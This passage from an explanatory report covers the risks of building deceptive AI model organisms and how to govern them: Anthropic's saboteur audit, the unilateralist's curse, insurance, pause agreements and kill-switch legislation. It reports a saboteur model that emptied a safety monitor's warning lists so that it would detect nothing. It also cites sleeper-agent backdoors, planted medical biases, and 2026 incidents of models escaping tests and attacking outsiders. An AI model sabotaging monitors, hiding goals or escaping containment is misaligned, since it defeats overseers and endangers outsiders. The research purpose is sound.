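For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code and trained three saboteurs on records of real work at the company. Anthropic uses its models to help develop later ones, so a model with harmful goals would have many opportunities to damage the company. When one of the saboteurs had to repair a crashed safety monitor during the audit, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs so that the monitor would run but detect no misalignment.

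A researcher then had two hours to tell the three saboteurs from two harmless models, using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated auditor. The researcher classified all five correctly. The auditor's report and scores clearly exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence against the other two. Anthropic learned that its audits still needed a person to read the most suspicious conversations, which it could not have learned from models that might all have been harmless.

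The evidence is still limited, because catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and these saboteurs had not been trained to hide. Treutlein and colleagues want future saboteurs to sabotage more subtly, conceal their aims and recognise audits. Each change would make the test more informative, but also make the model harder to catch if someone deployed it by mistake.

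One reply is that a flaw can arise realistically in a small model. One of AISI's most misaligned models had only 7 billion parameters. But some failures may not occur in small models. The hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* survived only in large models, and among open-weight models, training on insecure code consistently misaligned only those with more than 200 billion parameters. Researchers who use only small models for safety could wrongly conclude that these problems are rare.

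The danger also depends on what the model can reach. To measure sabotage, Treutlein and colleagues took single steps from recorded work and had the model write them again. Nobody has to run the resulting commands, so a capable saboteur can provide realistic evidence without access to a real system. This protection depends entirely on containment, and in 2026 models without any planted aim broke out of tests or attacked outsiders.

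Those incidents also weaken the 2023 reassurance that models are not capable enough to do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves recommended reassessing the risks once the research had progressed.

### Which precautions are rules

The 2023 article recommended small models and treated keeping organisms private as a condition of low risk. Neither is now general practice.

| Precaution | Where researchers followed it | Where they did not |
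|---|---|---|
| Use the smallest suitable model | Olmo 7B at AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs |
| Keep the model away from outside systems | Isolated coding environments at AISI | No exception reported in these experiments |
| Withhold the weights | Claude and GPT-4o organisms | AuditBench, the rebuilt audit model and some of AISI's trained models |

The releases let outsiders test audit methods on the same models. They probably add little danger, because the original models were already public and anyone with enough computing power could train similar flaws into them. Still, Wang and colleagues released models with planted medical biases, including a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. A clinic that unknowingly used one of these models could hurt someone. Published training documents could also end up in the data for later models, and Golechha and colleagues think documents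 about cheating may already have done so.

In these publications, choosing a small model and withholding its weights are recommendations or habits, not binding rules. Developers may have unpublished internal rules. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, do not describe how Anthropic contained its saboteurs, but it may still have taken precautions. Anthropic's published safety policy is a written rule, but as Hubinger describes it, the required safeguards depend on how capable a model is. Giving a model the goal of sabotaging the company would not by itself trigger stricter safeguards.

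Containment has the most written guidance. AISI and the Australian government both advise testers not to rely on a model's good behaviour. That advice is easy to accept for a model organism, because the researchers have trained it to behave badly.

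## Who decides on a risky test and who pays for the harm

Researchers who train a model to deceive usually decide for themselves whether their precautions are good enough. Even a careful group might be wrong one time in ten. When several groups can run the same test, it goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a test would do more harm than good, and each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one group runs it is

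1 − (1 − p)^N.

For five groups and a p of 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The harmful test is about four times as likely to happen as with one group, even though each group is just as careful.

The chance p depends on how harmful the test is. In the model, each group's estimate is the true value of the test plus a random error, and the group runs the test if its estimate is above zero. The table uses normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

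| Number of groups | Slightly harmful test (value −0.5) | Harmful test (value −1) | Very harmful test (value −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

In this model, honest mistakes are enough to cause harm, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so in 1859. He expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

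The 41% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same flawed study, they tend to be wrong together, and each extra group adds less risk.

### Votes, vetoes and blocked tests

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the groups share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but warn that people often still disagree after hearing the same facts. Some evidence is also dangerous to share.

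A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the "winner's curse": the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimate. Similarly, a group that wants to run a test should ask what the test is probably worth if every other group has decided against it.

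Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make a group when the true values of tests also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If there are two groups, each should run a test only if it estimates the test's value to be above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1. With four groups, using a threshold of 1 instead of 0 cuts the chance that anyone runs a test with a true value of −1 from 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that all four pass up a mildly useful test, with a true value of 0.5, from 1% to 23%.

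*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all collective action, because rational agents can allow for it. That is right in theory, but to allow for it, a group has to know roughly how many others could run the test and how reliable their estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation in practice.

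The remaining option is for each group to keep its own opinion but leave the decision to a common procedure. The next table compares procedures for five groups that each misjudge any test, good or bad, 10% of the time. In the last column, half of proposed tests are bad, a bad test loses 1,000 and a good one gains 10.

| Who has to approve | Bad tests that go ahead | Good tests blocked | Average cost of mistakes per proposed test |
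|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 41% | 0.001% | 205 |
| One group chosen in advance | 10% | 10% | 51 |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.3 |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8% | 0.6 |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 2.1 |

Majority voting leads to the fewest mistakes. But when a bad test does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good, the groups should require more than a majority, because stopping more bad tests is worth blocking some good ones. Requiring unanimity goes too far even then, because it gives every group a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic group decides for everyone instead of the most optimistic. Voting also helps much less if the groups tend to make the same mistakes.

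Deciding who should vote is harder. If only groups able to run the test can vote, the result may favour running it, because groups that thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do so. Such a vote also leaves out people who would suffer from an accident. Bostrom and colleagues see arguments for including these people, and for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result, but do not settle the matter.

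Scientists have sometimes managed to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. National laws can stop a risky test within a country, but the most permissive country may still allow it. The US policy of July 2026 on pathogen research, for example, cannot stop a foreign laboratory that takes no US money.

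The main objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall, but they reply that successes from acting alone may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to defend acting alone.

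The historical record is less useful as a guide when the harm is irreversible. Even a hundred useful acts of defiance would not show that the next dangerous test is worth running if a single accident could outweigh their combined benefits.

### When other people bear the harm

The curse arises even among groups that care equally about everyone. In practice, a laboratory gains a publication or a company gains a product, while most of the harm from a serious accident falls on outsiders. Economists call such harm an externality.

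Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, would have to pay only a tenth of the 1,000 that an accident costs. If an unsafe system causes an accident in a fraction q of tests, the company's expected loss per test is 0.05 × q × 100 = 5q. The test is worth 5 to the company, so it gains from testing whenever q is below 100%. If it had to pay the full cost, it would gain only when q is below 10%. When q is near 100%, the expected loss to the company and everyone else combined is about 50, for a benefit of 5.

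Outsiders may also benefit from a test. When a company finds and reports a dangerous ability, its competitors and the public learn about it without paying for the test. If testers have to pay for the harm but aren't rewarded for these benefits, they could end up testing too little.

### What insurance would cost

Liability makes whoever causes an accident pay for it afterwards. Compulsory insurance puts a price on the danger beforehand and ensures there is money for victims, at least up to the policy's limit. Drug trials in the European Union already work roughly like this. The law requires a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance or a similar guarantee.

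In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed extending the idea to research that endangers the public, using the H5N1 experiments as their main example. Someone would estimate a project's risk in money and add that amount to the project's cost. The estimate could come from an insurer, if laboratories had to buy liability insurance, or from a government-commissioned risk assessment. Funders would then compare the project's scientific merit with its full cost to society.

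An insurer would set the premium roughly as

premium = chance of an accident × expected payout + running costs + a charge for uncertainty.

For a hacking test with a 1% chance of doing $20 million of damage, the first part of the premium is $200,000. A second barrier that cut the chance to 0.2% would save $160,000 in premiums, so the tester would have a reason to install it if it cost less than that.

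When the same calculation is done for a dangerous virus, the result depends heavily on the risk estimate. The table uses a value of $10 million per life and leaves out the insurer's costs. For Fouchier's laboratory, it uses the upper end of his own risk range and assumes a pandemic would kill 80 million people.

| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | Basic premium per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | 0.0024 | $24,000 |
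| Gryphon Scientific, for all such US research | 80 to 80,000 | $800 million to $800 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, for one laboratory | 2,000 to 1.4 million | $20 billion to $14 trillion |

An insurer that accepted Fouchier's estimate could offer his laboratory full cover for little more than $24,000. If no insurer offered cover at about that price, that would suggest that people with money at stake did not trust his estimate. This is an advantage of the proposal, because a committee that accepts too low an estimate loses nothing of its own.

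However, no insurer could honour such a policy. Even 4 million deaths would cost $40 trillion at this value per life, more than the United States produces in a year. Insurers usually survive large claims by selling many policies that are unlikely to lead to claims at the same time, but a pandemic would lead to claims on life, health and business policies all at once. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there are too few here to do that. After an outbreak, victims might be unable to prove which laboratory the virus came from.

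Insurers would therefore cap the payout, which weakens the incentive. If the chance of an accident is 0.1% a year, cover limited to $1 billion has a basic premium of $1 million, whether the accident would kill a thousand people or 80 million. An uninsured laboratory's liability is limited in a similar way, because a laboratory with $100 million can lose no more than that. As a compromise, US law requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, and limits their liability beyond that.

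A government can avoid the insurer's problem by charging a fee equal to the full expected harm and accepting the risk itself. It still needs a trustworthy estimate of that harm, and the high end of the estimate the US government commissioned for pathogen research is a thousand times the low end.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to make AI developers pay for disasters too large to compensate: courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become much worse. If a test has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, the disaster costs an average of $100 million per test. To collect that amount, courts would have to award $10 billion in extra damages after each minor accident. A large company might be able to pay this, but a court would have to estimate how close the minor accident came to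 a disaster.

### The claim that others will run the test anyway

Refusing to run a risky test can be worthwhile even if somebody else might run it. If four other groups each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 34%, so refusing prevents the test about two times out of three.

Even if another group is certain to run a dangerous test, a second run adds danger. If each run has a 1% chance of causing an accident, five runs have a 4.9% chance of causing at least one, and the last four may add little information. This is a reason to run the test once, in the safest available place, and share the result.

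A careful group might therefore want to go first so that a careless one does not have to. Suppose an accident is ten times as likely if the careless group runs the test. Going first then lowers the total risk only if there is more than a 10% chance that the careless group would otherwise run the test but would not run it after seeing the result. If it would run the test half the time, but the result would stop it only one time in ten, that chance is 5%, and going first raises the total risk. A group may also be wrong to think it is the careful one. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each leading AI company may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

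Sharing test results works better in some fields than in others. Virologists can all learn from one experiment whether a particular strain spreads between ferrets, though publishing the details may help someone misuse them. A hacking test of one company's AI model does not show what another company's model can do, so each model still needs testing. AI companies can usefully share test methods, containment failures and warning signs. Sharing these quickly also matters. AISI's agents began attacking outsiders on 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI told the public about its own incident.

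### Agreeing to slow down

Companies could also agree in advance to stop when a test reveals danger. Felstead describes one such scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

1. Evaluators test the leading models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it and notifies the other developers.
3. The others pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

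Under this scheme, the whole industry can learn of a danger from a single test. But failing a test is also very expensive, so each company has a reason to test gently. In one version, every company signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That would reduce the temptation to go easy, provided the auditor gets full access to the models.

Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, says that a pause by one company while others continue "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. In 2023, signatories of an open letter asked all companies to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

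Company leaders have since become more willing to consider pacing, or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which the signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company paused its model training because of the Hugging Face attack. In September, Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Altman agreed the same day.

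US competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing on how to pause. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as automatically illegal, without considering its benefits. Felstead points out that the Supreme Court once rejected a safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies worry about antitrust scrutiny even when they cooperate on safety.

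Felstead suggests that officials issue guidance on safety agreements, or that Congress require developers to stop at set danger thresholds. Developers who stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion. An agreement only to share test results and reports of containment failures should be easier to defend, because it does not limit anyone's output.

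### The law on AI tests that go wrong

By early December, none of the investigations into the 2026 cyber tests had established who is legally responsible when a test harms outsiders. The European Commission has gone furthest in treating the incidents as a question of AI law. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests, which became public in October, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

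Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January. As of 6 December it had not announced any, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A fine would encourage developers to take more care but would not compensate the people they had harmed.

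The companies may not have broken the Act, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers internal research. Constantin (2026) also reports this dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Both sides can cite the text of the Act. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it never meant to test its model in the real world. The Commission can answer that the model acted in the real world anyway, and that developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks that arise during development. If the companies' reading is right, the Act does not cover the stage at which developers run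 models with the fewest safeguards.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing consumer protection powers to investigate AI safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported on 15 October that the agency had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also covers these demands. Eleven days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Consumer law fits these accidents poorly. The FTC can use it to punish a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, but the software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive was not a customer.

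A bill in Congress would deal with dangerous AI directly but would not cover most testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

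Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents are covered only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concluded that a repeat of OpenAI's escape would not appear to trigger the emergency powers, although the bill's sponsors had cited that escape as a reason for the bill.

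The exemption might still apply after a model escapes its test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so that part of the exemption arguably ends with the escape, but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Some exemption makes sense, since developers run tests to provoke this kind of behaviour and should not have to report every success as an emergency. Congress could limit the exemption to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test, which would keep that benefit.

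Quick action on AI legislation looks unlikely. In mid-September, senators of both parties expected no progress, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator John Kennedy then tried to advance a separate shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any senator can veto. The Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
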